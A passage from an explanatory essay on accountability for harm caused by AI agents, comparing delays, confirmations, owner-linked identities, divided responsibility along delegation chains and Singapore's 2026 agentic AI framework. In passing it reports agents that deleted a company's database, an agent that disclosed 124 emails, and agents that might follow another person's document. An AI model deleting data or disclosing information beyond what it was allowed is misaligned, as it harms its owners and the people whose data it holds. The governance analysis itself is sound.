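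A delay works only if someone notices the problem in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. Crane also proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Ash's case shows that the message would have to go to someone with authority over the data.

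Delays and confirmations suit different kinds of harm. A delay makes a deletion reversible even if the wrong person approved it. It can't undo a disclosure, such as the 124 emails that Ash listed, once the recipient has seen it. Disclosures have to be checked before the agent sends anything.

### Who has to answer for it

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital identity that ties each agent to a single accountable person. This owner gives the agent specific permissions, which expire after a set time unless the owner withdraws them earlier. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) discusses an argument for placing responsibility on the human. In this argument, responsibility passes along with the power to carry out a task when one person delegates it to another, but delegating to a program is a one-sided act that the human alone determines, and the program cannot accept a duty.

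This rule gives anyone who suffers a loss a definite person to turn to, but that person may have had no way to prevent the harm. Under a strict version, Crane would be responsible for a deletion that depended on Railway's design, and Railway would have less reason to change it. Tying each agent to one person also doesn't settle who is responsible when agents with different owners cause harm together, as Ash and Jarvis might have done if both had followed Negev's document.

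Another proposal divides responsibility along the chain of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), defines delegation as assigning tasks and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. The paper recommends matching the strictness of the arrangement to the task, with stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, than for drafting an email.

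Tomašev and colleagues also warn about long chains, in which a person instructs one agent, which instructs another. Each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the end unchallenged. They want agents to recognise when a request that looks acceptable is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a human. The models that Laddha and colleagues tested rarely pointed out contradictory instructions, so designers should not yet rely on agents to question ambiguous requests.

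The advantage of dividing responsibility is that each party answers for what it controlled. If a dealer's agent supplied a wrong price to the hospital's research assistant, the dealer would answer for the price and the hospital for how it used the price. But the parties must establish afterwards what each agent did, and the experts and models in the attribution studies often disagreed about that. The injured person may have to wait while the parties blame one another. A person or an organisation must also bear each share of the responsibility, since an agent cannot pay damages.

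A different approach places duties on the companies that develop and deploy agents, before anything goes wrong. Singapore published official guidance of this kind on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the guidance recommends technical and other measures for organisations that deploy agents. JD Supra's legal summary, *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026), says organisations should assess an agent's autonomy, its links to other systems and possible knock-on effects in advance. They should also allocate responsibilities clearly and set points that require human approval.

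Such duties apply whether or not anyone finds the decisive error in a particular run, and they fall on companies that can change the design. They do not by themselves settle who compensates whom. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has met them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined legal texts and leading AI developers' publications about controls on AI used inside the companies. These documents do not identify who carries out four tasks: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders cannot check.

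The proposals are compatible if they apply at different stages. A rental firm that lost its bookings had a contract with PocketOS and could turn to PocketOS first. PocketOS could then settle responsibility with Railway and Cursor according to what each had controlled. Official duties would require all three companies to have safeguards in place beforehand. People whose agents meet on a chat server usually have no contract with each other, but each owner can still decide in advance who may give their agent which orders.
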